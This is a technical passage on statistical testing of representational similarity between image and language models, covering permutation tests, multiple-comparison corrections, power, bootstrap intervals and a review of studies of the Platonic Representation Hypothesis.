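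### Choosing the layers on separate inputs

A researcher can also avoid the problem by choosing the layers on one set of inputs and testing them on another. With 1,024 photographs and captions, the researcher would choose the best pair of layers on a random 512 and run an ordinary permutation test for that pair on the other 512. This is a single test on data that had no influence on the choice, so the p-value needs no correction. The search also doesn't inflate the score from the second half, whereas maxT corrects the p-value but leaves the raw maximum too high.

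Splitting the inputs leaves only half of them for the test, so the test loses some power. It also doubles the chance level of mutual kNN, to 10/511, unless the researcher halves k as well. Trying several random splits and reporting the best one would bring back the original selection problem.

The choice of layers may vary from sample to sample. *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You* (2025) uses mutual kNN to decide which layers of an image model and a language model to join, and checks how consistent the choice is across validation sets of different sizes.

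### Testing many pairs of models

With many models, the researcher usually wants a result for each pair of models, not just the best one. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs, and if none of them had been related, a cut-off of 0.05 would have produced about ten false positives. Two standard corrections are *Holm's method* and the *Benjamini–Hochberg method*. Both sort the p-values from smallest to largest and give each its own cut-off:

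| | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The probability of even one false positive | The expected share of false positives among the rejections |
| Cut-off for the j-th smallest of m p-values | α / (m − j + 1) | jα / m |
| Procedure | Start with the smallest p-value and stop at the first one above its cut-off | Find the largest p-value at or below its cut-off, and reject it and all smaller ones |
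| Result if all 204 p-values are 1/501 | No rejections | 204 rejections |

The last row is close to what happened, because most of the pairs had the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles can give, about 0.002. Holm's first cut-off is 0.05/204, or about 0.00025, so the method rejects nothing. Benjamini–Hochberg can start from the largest p-value, whose cut-off is 0.05, and reject everything. Holm's method fails here because 500 shuffles are too few to give a p-value below its first cut-off, so the failure doesn't mean that the evidence is weak.

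Benjamini–Hochberg can also miss related pairs when there are too few shuffles. If only a few of the 204 pairs were related, at least nine would need the smallest possible p-value, 1/501, before the method could reject the null hypothesis for any of them. If every p-value is below 0.05, as it was for Gröger and colleagues, the correction doesn't change the result.

The correction mattered when You and colleagues required almost exact agreement on distances. Spanning-tree overlap then remained significant for 82 of the same number of pairs. With the expected share of false positives limited to 5%, about four of the 82 could easily be false.

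The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. These tests reuse both models and inputs, so it may not apply here. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli is valid under any dependence. It divides every cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/204, or about 5.9, and would still reject the null hypothesis for all 204 pairs if every p-value were 1/501.

MaxT can also correct for searching over model pairs, provided that every comparison uses the same photographs and captions. In each round, the researcher applies the same shuffle to all the language models and records the highest score across all pairs of models and layers. A few hundred shuffles are enough to test whether any of the models are related. Using the same threshold to identify which pairs are related also requires assuming that real relations among other pairs don't change the null distribution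 of the unrelated ones. Mutual kNN suits MaxT because its chance level is the same for every pair.

### 204 pairs are not 204 observations

The sample size for testing whether similarity grows with capability is the number of models, not pairs. The 204 pairs come from only 12 language models and 17 image models, so each language model's capability appears in 17 pairs.

The models are also related. The language models belong to three families: BLOOMZ (five models), OpenLLaMA (three) and LLaMA (four). OpenLLaMA is an open reproduction of LLaMA, so those two families aren't fully separate. The image models belong to five families, and one of these consists of fine-tuned versions of the models in another.

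The smallest correlation that is significant at the 0.05 level depends heavily on what we count as an independent observation:

| Unit | Number | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 204 | 0.14 |
| Language models | 12 | 0.58 |
| Language-model families | 3 | 0.997 |

After calibration, Gröger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between capability and linear CKA across all 204 pairs. With 204 independent observations, this would be very strong evidence that similarity grows with capability, but with 12 it would not be significant. Averaging each language model's scores over the 17 image models would leave 12 data points and probably raise the correlation, because differences between image models would no longer add scatter. The paper reports no significance test for these correlations.

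Herbst and colleagues did report p-values, for 21 language models from six families. They correlated each model's score on MMLU with its mutual kNN to DINOv3, using three sets of captions. Their p-values agree with the standard formula for 21 independent models. The last column below gives the p-values for the same correlations if each family counted as only one observation:

| Captions | Correlation | p, 21 observations | p, 6 observations |
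|---|---|---|---|
| DOCCI: long, detailed, written by people | 0.66 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| WIT: short, from Wikipedia | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| CC3M: short, synthetic | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

Six is too pessimistic, because models within a family differ in capability. A rough formula for the effective number of observations is

m / [1 + (s − 1) × ρ_c × ρ_e],

where m is the number of models and s is the average family size. ρ_c measures how alike family members are in capability, and ρ_e how alike they are in the part of similarity that capability doesn't explain. Both are 1 if family members are identical and 0 if they are no more alike than other models. If both were 0.7, the 21 models would be worth about nine. A correlation of 0.66 needs ten observations to be significant, and one of 0.46 needs nineteen. The DOCCI result is therefore plausible but not secure, and the WIT result depends on treating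 the models as almost fully independent.

Choosing a benchmark adds another search. On DOCCI, Herbst and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.73 with ARC, a test of science questions, and no significant correlation with GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A researcher who wanted to report only the benchmark with the highest correlation could use maxT again, by shuffling the sets of benchmark scores among the models, keeping each set intact, and recording the highest correlation after each shuffle.

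### Shuffling models and families

Suppose three families have four language models each. Ranked from least to most capable, the models in the weakest family are 1–4, those in the middle one 5–8 and those in the strongest 9–12. Their mutual kNN with an image model is 0.10 for every model in the weakest family, 0.13 in the middle one and 0.16 in the strongest. The correlation between rank and similarity is 0.95, and treating the twelve models as independent gives a p-value of about 0.000003. Yet similarity doesn't grow with capability within any family. The strongest family may score highest because it was trained on more text about the things in the photographs.

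If we shuffle the capability ranks within each family, the correlation stays at 0.95 every time, so the p-value is 1. If we shuffle whole families instead, the three families have only six possible orders, so the p-value can't be below 1/6, however many models each family contains. Three families are therefore too few to establish a trend between families.

For each of 17 image models, You et al. computed the rank correlation between size and similarity within each of three families of language models (12 models in total), then averaged the 51 results. To get the reference distribution, they shuffled the sizes within each family, using the same assignment for every image model so that the reuse of models stayed the same. They tried all 5! × 3! × 4! = 17,280 assignments for the language models and all 124,416 for the image models.

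They used this test to check whether the trend weakens as the required agreement on distances becomes stricter, and found that it does. The p-values therefore apply to the weakening, not to the growth. For ordinary mutual kNN, the correlation within language model families averaged 0.91, so the growth in this set of models isn't just a difference between families. It could still come from width or depth rather than capability.

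To estimate a correlation's uncertainty range, a researcher can resample whole families with replacement and recompute the correlation each time. With three families there are only ten different resamples, and three of those repeat a single family three times. Resampling the 204 pairs individually would give a much narrower range, but only because it would treat repeated uses of the same model as new evidence. If the conclusion should also apply to image models in general, the researcher should resample both sides separately and keep every pair between the selected models.

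A trend can also be tested on models that had no part in establishing it. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to the language models from Huh and colleagues' original study, then used it to predict how similar newer, stronger models would be to DINOv2. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, so the line predicted the newer models' similarity worse than their average would have. For two benchmarks closer to next-word prediction, R² was 0.30 and 0.49. The predictions on reasoning benchmarks still failed when they left out instruction-tuned and distilled models, many of which are close relatives of other models. But the remaining newer models also come in families, so their number overstates the evidence against the trend, just as the 204 pairs overstate the evidence for it.

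## Sample size, power and error bars

Correcting for a search keeps false positives rare, but a test can also miss a relation that exists. If a test doesn't reject independence, the representations may be unrelated, but there may also have been too few inputs or too much noise, or the measure may not detect the kind of relation they have. Neither the p-value nor a calibrated score of zero can distinguish these cases. Failing to reject independence is evidence of a weak or absent relation only if the test had high power to detect a stronger one.

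### What power depends on

Gröger and colleagues generated synthetic representations with a common signal in one, five or ten directions, and added noise. The signal remained detectable at higher noise levels when it was stronger or spread over more directions. It was hard to tell from the raw scores where detection failed. In a related simulation, the scores stayed at about 0.4 to 0.6 even when the noise had overwhelmed the signal.

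For linear CKA, we can estimate how these factors combine. Suppose each layer has d independent units with variance 1, and let c be the true CKA, the value with unlimited inputs.

1. In each network, the similarity between two different inputs is typically about √d in size. If the networks are unrelated, the product of their two similarities averages zero, with a standard deviation of d.
2. Averaging over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs reduces that standard deviation to about √2 × d/n.
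3. If the networks are related, the product averages c × d.

The relation therefore raises the score by about n × c/√2 standard deviations of the null distribution. The width cancels out. For 80% power at the 0.05 level, the score has to rise by about 2.5 standard deviations, so the test needs roughly

n ≈ 3.5 / c

inputs. This assumes that the layers vary in many directions, which makes the shuffled scores roughly normal. On the same assumption, the power is:

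| Inputs, n | True CKA 0.001 | True CKA 0.003 | True CKA 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6% | 8% | 23% |
| 512 | 10% | 29% | 98% |
| 1,024 | 18% | 70% | over 99% |
| 4,096 | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

The number of common directions affects power through c. If r of the d directions have a correlation of ρ across the networks and the rest are unrelated, then c = rρ²/d. With 1,000 directions and ρ = 0.5, the test needs about 140 inputs to detect 100 common directions, about 1,400 to detect ten and about 14,000 to detect one.

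The number of inputs needed rises steeply with noise. If every unit is a common signal of variance 1 plus independent noise of variance σ², then ρ = 1/(1 + σ²) and c = ρ². When the noise has three times the signal's standard deviation, c = 0.01, which takes 350 inputs to detect. Doubling the noise's standard deviation raises the number to about 4,800.

Power depends just as much on the choice of measure. When a weak relation is spread evenly over many directions, mutual kNN uses only a small part of the evidence. With 1,024 inputs, k = 10 and c = 0.01, its average score is about 0.0105, compared with a chance level of 0.0098. Its power is below 20%, while CKA's is over 99%. Adding inputs increases mutual kNN's power only slightly if k stays at 10.

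CKA can also miss a match spread over many directions when one unrelated direction holds much of the variance. Suppose half the variance in each network lies along one direction that is unrelated across the two, and the other half is spread over 1,000 directions that match perfectly. The true CKA is 0.001, so the test needs several thousand inputs to detect the match. Removing the largest principal component from each network raises the true CKA to 1. This step doesn't use the pairing, so the test remains valid if the researcher decides on it in advance.

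### Planning a test by simulation

Real layers rarely satisfy the assumptions behind these formulas, so it is safer to estimate power by simulation:

1. Fix the measure, the layers to search, the number of shuffles and the cut-off, exactly as for the real test.
2. Decide on the smallest relation worth detecting, such as ten common directions with a correlation of 0.5.
3. Create two unrelated representation matrices with n rows and add a common signal of that size to both.
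4. Run the whole test, including the layer search and the shuffles, and record whether it rejects independence.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 500 times with new random numbers. The share of rejections is the estimated power.
6. If the power is below 80%, increase n and start again from step 3.

For a relation that involves every unit, a proof by Gröger and colleagues supplies a simple recipe:

x = √ρ u + √(1 − ρ) v and y = √ρ u + √(1 − ρ) w,

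where u, v and w are independent lists of d standard normal numbers. Matching units of x and y then have a correlation of ρ. Real activations with shuffled captions are a better starting point than Gaussian noise, because they preserve the uneven variances of real layers.

With 500 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Running the simulation with no signal is also useful. If the test then rejects independence in clearly more than 5% of runs, the procedure contains a mistake.

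The simulation has to include the layer search because searching reduces power. With 768 independent pairs of layers, the maxT threshold would be about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, instead of 1.6 for a single pair. Detecting a true CKA of 0.01 in just one of those pairs would take about 660 inputs instead of 350. Choosing the layers on one half of the inputs and testing them on the other would take about 700, provided the first half led to the right choice.

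### Putting an interval around a score

Shuffled scores show how much a score varies when there is no relation. To estimate how much the observed score would vary with a new set of photographs and captions, researchers usually use the *bootstrap*, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population. The researcher draws n photograph-caption pairs from the data with replacement and recomputes the score. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the standard deviation of the results estimates the score's standard error. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% interval.

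Drawing with replacement causes a problem for similarity scores because it produces copies. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original inputs, and each row has, on average, one other copy of itself. Two copies are at distance zero in both networks, so the networks match perfectly on that pair even if their representations are unrelated.

With 1,024 inputs, only about one pair in 1,024 consists of copies of the same input, but that can be enough to distort RSA. Suppose the distances between different inputs average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The zero distance between copies is then 20 standard deviations below the average, which raises the ordinary correlation between two unrelated distance tables from 0 to about 0.28. Rank correlation limits the increase to about 0.003 with 1,024 inputs, but it is still about 0.07 with 40 inputs.

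Duplicated inputs raise mutual kNN substantially, whatever the distances are. With k = 10, about one of each input's ten neighbours is its own copy in both networks, so unrelated representations score about 0.11 instead of 0.01. Duplicates also inflate debiased CKA, because it removes only the comparison of each row with itself, not with its copies. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 independent units, the average debiased CKA for unrelated representations rises from 0 to about 0.5.

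For RSA, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) leaves out every entry that compares an input with itself or a copy of itself. The same idea works for mutual kNN if an input's copies can't count as its neighbours, but repeated copies of other inputs can still fill up its neighbour list.

A simpler option for mutual kNN is to draw random halves of the data without replacement, which produces no copies. If a score from n inputs has variance σ²/n, scores from random halves vary around the full score with variance

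σ² × (2/n − 1/n) = σ²/n,

so their standard deviation is the standard error we want. Halving k as well, from 10 to 5, keeps the chance level the same. The intervals tend to be too wide if the score is close to chance.

### Resampling inputs and subjects together

Neuroscientists usually want their conclusions to hold for new people as well as new pictures. The method of Schütt and colleagues resamples both, which they call subjects and conditions. For neural networks, the counterpart of several people might be several copies of one design, each trained from different random starting weights.

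If S is the variance due to the choice of subjects, C the variance due to the choice of inputs and E the variance due to measurement noise, the variance of a score over repeated experiments is S + C + E. Resampling only subjects gives about S + E, and resampling only inputs gives C + E. But Schütt and colleagues show that resampling both at once gives

S + C + 3E,

which counts the noise three times. Their correction combines the three bootstraps:

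2 × [(S + E) + (C + E)] − (S + C + 3E) = S + C + E.

For example, if S = 1, C = 4 and E = 2, the true variance is 7. The uncorrected bootstrap gives 11, which makes the error bars 25% too wide. The corrected bootstrap gives 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7.

The first evaluation of the method used artificial data in which two models predicted the distances between brain responses equally well over a pool of 1,000 inputs. Each simulated experiment used a smaller random selection of those inputs. Tests that treated only the subjects as random had a false-positive rate that grew with the number of subjects and reached 60% with 40. This happens because one model always does slightly better on a particular selection of inputs, and adding subjects makes researchers more confident in a difference that would disappear with other inputs. Tests that also resampled the inputs kept the rate below 5%.

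In more realistic checks, Schütt and colleagues used simulated brain scans based on AlexNet, an early image network, along with real scans of five people and recordings from mouse visual cortex. They compared the bootstrap's estimate of the variation with the actual variation across repeated samples. The corrected method was accurate with at least about 20 subjects and 40 inputs. With fewer inputs, it tended to overestimate the variation, which makes a test conservative. With very few subjects, resampling subjects alone underestimated the variation, which produces false positives.

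A reviewer asked whether such low false-positive rates meant the method missed real differences. Schütt and colleagues replied that the tests looked too cautious mainly in simulations where the two models were exactly equal on the chosen inputs. When the models were equal only on average, the less cautious tests failed.

### Testing a score against zero

A t-test, which divides the similarity score by its standard error, is used to judge whether the score is too far from zero to be due to chance. The same reviewer objected that this test assumes a null distribution centred on zero. The reviewer argued that if true similarity can't be negative, negative scores come only from noise or the choice of inputs, and the test may not support conclusions about a whole population.

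Schütt and colleagues answered that correlations between distance tables can be truly negative, when inputs that are close in one representation are far apart in the other. They pointed out that any table of distances has a perfectly opposite one, made by reversing the sign of every distance and adding a constant large enough to satisfy the triangle inequality. They also said the test against chance is easy to pass, because physically similar pictures tend to be similar in almost any representation.

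Testing whether a score is above zero works for RSA, whose chance level is zero, but not for raw CKA or mutual kNN. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, a mutual kNN of 0.0098 is at chance level, but it would be almost ten standard errors above zero if the standard error were 0.001. The permutation test is the right one for these measures.

### Centered kernel distance and the number of inputs

Most of this advice is based on approximations or simulations, but for centered kernel distance (CKD), Xiong and colleagues prove how fast the error shrinks. Squared CKD is the average squared difference between the two networks' centered similarities, with each similarity averaged over all the units that could have been recorded.

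A direct estimate is too high on average because it sometimes compares an input, or a unit, with itself. The unbiased estimator skips both kinds of comparison. If M is the number of inputs, N_X and N_Y are the numbers of recorded units, and

ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y,

the variance of the estimate of CKD² is at most

C × (CKD² × ε + ε²),

where C depends on how extreme the activations can be. The bound is tighter when the representations are more alike.

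The number of dimensions of the input space doesn't appear in ε, and under typical conditions C doesn't depend on it either, which is unusual. Learning how a single unit responds to every possible image may take exponentially more images as the dimension grows. Under a standard smoothness assumption, halving the squared error takes 64 times as many images in ten dimensions and about two quadrillion times as many in a hundred. For CKD, doubling both the inputs and the units halves ε whether there are ten dimensions or a hundred, so complex photographs don't by themselves require enormous samples.

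The bound also implies that inputs and units should be roughly equal in number. With 1,000 inputs and 100 units per network, ε is 0.021. Using ten times as many inputs reduces it only to 0.0201, while using ten times as many units reduces it to 0.003. Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern in random networks, trained image networks and recordings from two monkeys. In an artificial network, however, a researcher can record every unit. If the question concerns only those units, the inputs are the only sample, and their number limits precision.

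The theorem gives a rate but not a required number of inputs, because Xiong and colleagues didn't try to find the smallest C. They recommend estimating the variance by bootstrapping inputs and units together, except when CKD is close to zero, where the bootstrap is unreliable. CKD also depends on the scale of the activations, so the same value can mean different things for different networks.

### Showing that a relation is negligible

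An *equivalence test* can show that a relation is smaller than a chosen margin, though no finite sample can show that it is exactly zero. The researcher fixes the margin before seeing the scores, computes a confidence interval and checks whether all of it lies below the margin. Researchers usually use a 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side, so the probability of wrongly declaring a relation negligible is at most about 5%.

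Suppose a researcher decides that a true CKA below 0.01 would be too small to matter, and then observes a debiased CKA of 0.002. For layers that vary in many directions, the standard error near zero is about √2/n. The conclusion depends on the number of inputs:

| Inputs | 90% interval | Independence rejected? | Below the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −0.016 to 0.020 | No | Not shown |
| 1,024 | −0.0003 to 0.0043 | No | Yes |
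| 10,240 | 0.0018 to 0.0022 | Yes | Yes |

With 128 inputs, the data are consistent with no relation, but also with one twice as large as the margin. With 1,024, the researcher can say that any relation is negligible by the chosen standard. With 10,240, it is clear that a relation exists and that it is negligible.

For an 80% chance of success if the true CKA is zero, the number of inputs needed is again about 3.5 divided by the margin, or 350 here. In real data, the standard deviation of the shuffled scores is a safer standard error than the bootstrap estimate, because HSIC near independence has the same problem as CKD near zero. As a check, one can simulate a relation exactly at the margin, where no more than about 5% of the intervals should lie entirely below the margin.

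The margin is the hardest part to justify. One option is to set it at the score of a relation that everyone would consider trivial, such as that between two networks that agree only on whether a photograph shows an animal. The conclusion also applies only to the measure used. In the earlier example of y = x², linear CKA would fall below any margin with enough inputs, even though x determines y.

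## Results for images, video and text

Much of the evidence for and against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis comes from the same 1,024 photographs and captions from Wikipedia. Huh and colleagues used them in 2024, and two 2026 studies, one by Gröger and colleagues and one by You and colleagues, reused them with largely the same models. This makes the results easy to compare, but agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

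### The 2024 experiment

Huh and colleagues compared three families of language models (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with five families of image models. The last column gives the number of models in the 2026 reanalyses:

| Image models | What they learned to do | Words used in training | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K | Name the object in a photograph | Category labels | 4 |
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of a photograph | None | 3 |
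| DINOv2 | Represent different views of a photograph alike | None | 4 |
| CLIP | Match photographs to captions | Captions | 3 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | The same, then name objects | Captions and labels | 3 |

Only MAE and DINOv2 were trained without labels or captions. For the other ten models, some of the agreement with language models may come from that text.

The researchers averaged each language model's representations over the tokens, cut off extreme activations and rescaled every representation to length 1. They computed mutual kNN with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Using only the last token gave no strong signal, and prompting the model to complete a sentence about the image gave slightly lower scores than averaging. If these results influenced the choice of averaging, the researchers searched over ways of extracting representations as well as pairs of layers.

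Huh and colleagues ranked the language models by how well each one predicted 4 million tokens of web text. Alignment with the image models rose roughly linearly with this ability, and better image models also tended to align better with language models. The highest score, 0.16, means that two networks shared about 1.6 of every ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 of every ten by chance. CLIP models scored higher than the others, but their scores fell after fine-tuning on object names.

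Huh and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to test whether short captions limit the agreement. They took photographs with very detailed descriptions and had a language model summarise the descriptions at several lengths. The longer the summary, the better its representation agreed with the photograph's. This fits their view that two networks' representations can agree only as far as the networks' inputs contain the same information.

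"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 image models with each other on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that performed well on more of 19 visual tasks had representations more similar to one another. However, 61 of the models were small networks, some trained on synthetic images, and the other 17 were mostly larger transformers from a few families. The strongest models may therefore be alike partly because they have similar designs and training data.

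Huh and colleagues had not seen the same convergence in robotics, and they thought systems built for one narrow task might never converge. They also suggested that researchers may be producing similar models because they prefer human-like systems and use the same hardware.

### The same pairs after calibration

The 2024 experiment had no shuffled baseline. Gröger and colleagues added one for 12 language models and 17 image models. They used 500 shuffles per pair and applied each shuffle to all layers at once. The layers had between 0.19 and 8 times as many units as inputs, so the chance level of raw CKA could vary greatly from model to model.

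All 204 pairs rejected independence, with both global and neighbour-based measures. What calibration changed was the correlation between similarity and the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (DINOv2 only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
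| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Cycle-kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Calibration hardly changes mutual kNN scores because the measure's chance level is low and the same for every model. The threshold for the best of several hundred layer pairs is about 0.014, so a raw score of 0.16 becomes a calibrated score of about 0.15. The other models' scores fall by similar amounts, so the trend remains.

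The main finding of 2024 therefore still holds, because it was about mutual kNN. Huh and colleagues described the trend in CKA as very weak, which is compatible with the raw correlation of 0.86. A correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how much, so a small rise can still produce a high correlation.

The result for debiased CKA is harder to explain. Its average over shuffled pairings is zero at any width, so its raw correlation of 0.65 can't come from a chance level that grows with width. Searching over layers can still raise the best chance score, but with 1,024 inputs it should do so by only about 0.005. A correction that small could remove the trend only if the rise in debiased CKA was tiny to begin with, or if the thresholds varied much more between models than this estimate suggests.

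The correlation with capability is 0.65 for raw debiased CKA, 0.45 for calibrated linear CKA and −0.01 for calibrated debiased CKA, although all three measures correct for width. Width almost certainly inflated the original CKA trend, but the evidence that no global trend remains is weaker, especially with only 12 language models.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, which they call the "Aristotelian" hypothesis. They found the same pattern in each of the five image families, with cut-offs of 0.01 and 0.10, and when they replaced the models' ranks with the models' measured ability to predict text. They describe the hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, and their results as evidence for it rather than proof.

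### Which inputs are near, and how near

Two networks could agree that the poodle is the beagle's nearest neighbour but disagree on how close they are. To test agreement on distances, Gröger and colleagues used CKA with an RBF kernel. When the kernel's bandwidth σ is small, it counts only nearby inputs as similar. At σ = 0.1, raw scores were close to 1, but calibrated scores were about zero and most model pairs showed no significant similarity. At σ = 0.5, 2 and 5, significant similarity appeared, but it stopped rising with capability among the larger models. The researchers concluded that networks agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on local distances.

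The non-significant result is weak evidence for this because the kernel was very narrow. If two inputs are a distance of 1 apart, their similarity at σ = 0.1 is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². Even at a distance of 0.3, it is only 0.01. Almost every input is similar only to itself in both networks, which explains why the raw scores are close to 1. Shuffling therefore changes the scores little, and the outcome depends on the few closest pairs of inputs. Such a test would have little power to detect agreement on the distances between ordinary neighbours.

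### Spanning trees and stricter distances

You et al. accept the calibration but reject the conclusion that convergence is local. The trend in CKA might have weakened because CKA depends on the size of distances, not because it is global. Spanning-tree overlap is also global but ignores the size of distances, so it helps to show which property explains the weaker trend.

After calibration, all 204 pairs were significant with spanning-tree overlap, and the scores rose with model size much as they did with mutual kNN. Across the pairs, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.968. You and colleagues then required the distances to agree as well, and tightened this requirement by lowering τ. "Score kept" is the average calibrated score as a share of the score without any distance requirement:

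| Strictness, τ | Mutual kNN: score kept | Significant pairs | Spanning tree: score kept | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 100% | 204 | 100% | 204 |
| 1 | 86% | 204 | 83% | 204 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 204 | 35% | 204 |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 204 | 5.5% | 201 |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 204 | 0.9% | 174 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 183 | 0.2% | 82 |

The scores were bound to fall, but at τ = 1 they kept 86% of their value, which implies that the two networks' distances to a shared neighbour typically differ by roughly 15% after rescaling. The significance of that difference depends on how much the distances vary. In a layer where all the neighbours are almost equally far away, a 15% difference could be larger than the whole range of distances.

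The significant results at strict settings don't show that the distances agree. The true pairing has many more common neighbours than a shuffled one, so it would usually score higher even if each common neighbour received a random weight.

You and colleagues rely more on the trend. The next table shows the average rank correlation between model size and calibrated score within model families:

| Strictness, τ | Language model size: mutual kNN | Language model size: spanning tree | Image model size: mutual kNN | Image model size: spanning tree |
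|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.36 | −0.17 |

The fall from τ = 1 to τ = 0.0001 was significant in all four columns (p ≤ 0.016). Because it occurred with both measures, You and colleagues conclude that whether a measure compares relations or distances matters much more than whether it is local or global. They call this "structure over geometry".

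The weaker trend could be a result of noisier scores. Lower scores alone don't explain it, because rank correlations don't change if all scores shrink by the same factor. A spanning tree over 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and 0.2% of those is about two, so at the strictest setting the score amounts to at most about two links, even if the two trees are identical. A score based on so few links would lose its correlation with model size whether or not larger models agreed better on distances. Noise may also explain why fewer pairs were significant with the spanning tree than with mutual kNN, which compares ten neighbours for each of the 1,024 inputs.

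The drop between no requirement and τ = 0.1 is more convincing, because over a third of the score remains. For language models, the correlation falls by more than half with mutual kNN and by about half with the spanning tree. For image models, it falls much less.

The pattern doesn't depend on one definition of distance. You and colleagues got similar results after changing how they rescaled the distances and after replacing distances with cosine similarities. They also tried distances that follow the local shape of the data instead of straight lines, while keeping the same neighbours and links. With these distances, mutual kNN and the spanning tree kept about 3% of their scores at τ = 0.01.

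### Video and text

Gröger and colleagues repeated their analysis with 1,024 videos and their descriptions. They used four sizes of VideoMAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos, and the same three families of language models. Calibrated CKA again showed no trend with capability. Mutual kNN rose with the capability of the language model, but only for the two larger video networks, so the smaller video networks seem to have limited the similarity.

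Additional training on Kinetics, a collection of video clips labelled with human actions, raised these four networks' neighbour agreement with the language models. As with CLIP, some of this agreement may come from the words used in training.

You et al. used videos from the same collection and found significant similarity in all 143 pairs of visual and language models, using both mutual kNN and spanning-tree overlap. At τ = 1, mutual kNN kept 81% of its score and spanning-tree overlap kept 79%. At τ = 0.01, both kept about 4%. At the strictest setting, 123 pairs were still significant with mutual kNN and 67 with spanning-tree overlap.

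However, only three of their 11 visual models processed video. The other eight were DINOv2 and CLIP models that received a single frame from the middle of each video, so 104 of the 143 pairs compared still images with text. Only the largest video network had the extra training on Kinetics, so the effects of its size and its training can't be separated. The results show that the pattern holds for another data set, but they provide less evidence about whether networks represent motion and language in related ways.

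### Attributes as the common structure

None of these tests explains why networks would agree on neighbours. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that networks recognise the same attributes in an input and add them up. The idea that representations are sums of attribute directions is known as the linear representation hypothesis. They write the representation of an input X as

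f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η.

Z is a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes X has, and it is the same for every network. M lists the strength of each attribute, ⊙ multiplies Z and M entry by entry, and each column of A is the direction that represents one attribute. M, A and the error η can differ between networks.

The similarity of two inputs then has three parts. The signal is the product of the two inputs' strengths on each attribute they share, summed over those attributes. The bias arises because the directions for different attributes aren't quite perpendicular, and the noise comes from η.

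Suppose the beagle's attributes are "animal", "dog" and "lawn", and the poodle's are "animal", "dog" and "kitchen". The dogs share two attributes, so they should be close in any good network. The oranges share only "kitchen" with the poodle and only "orange colour" with the ferry. Their nearest neighbour therefore depends on which of these attributes a network represents more strongly, and this may well differ between an image network and a text network.

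Bangachev and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. For example, suppose every input has ten equally strong attributes, and bias and noise together change any similarity by at most 0.1. In every such network, two inputs that share five or more attributes then have a similarity of at least 0.4, and two inputs that share two or fewer have a similarity below 0.4. Only pairs that share three or four attributes can reach 0.4 in one network and fall below it in another.

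The model can also explain why neighbours might match when CKA is low. Suppose each of 1,024 inputs shares many attributes with ten others, and its similarity to each of those ten is 0.4 in both networks. All its other similarities are noise of about 0.05, unrelated between the two networks. The ten nearest neighbours would match almost perfectly, but debiased CKA would be only about 0.39, because there are about a hundred times as many noisy similarities, even though each is small.

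To test whether common attributes cause the alignment, Bangachev and colleagues trained a separate *sparse autoencoder* on the representations of each model they studied. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a representation from a small number of active features, in one case 128 out of a dictionary of 16,384. If common attributes do cause the alignment, these features should agree better across networks than the original representations do. They typically did, including across modalities.

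This supports the account but doesn't rule out other explanations. Rebuilding a representation from its strongest features also removes noise, which could raise the agreement even if the features weren't attributes of the world. If the measure is CKA, the comparison also needs a baseline for each kind of representation, because sparse features may vary along a different number of directions.

Two simpler experiments dealt with bias and noise. In the first, subtracting each model's average representation and then rescaling to length 1 consistently raised alignment. The rescaling matters because subtracting the average alone doesn't change the distances between representations. The second experiment compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words, and found better agreement for more frequent words. The disagreement was consistent with an error proportional to one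 over the square root of a word's frequency, which is how errors normally shrink with more data. A word 100 times rarer would then have ten times the error. But frequent words differ from rare ones in other ways too, and this experiment included only text models.

### Where the claims conflict

The four papers are compatible with the finding that image and language models agree on neighbours more than expected by chance, and that this agreement increases with capability in the models tested. You et al. reproduced the calibrated mutual kNN trend, and Bangachev et al. set out to explain it.

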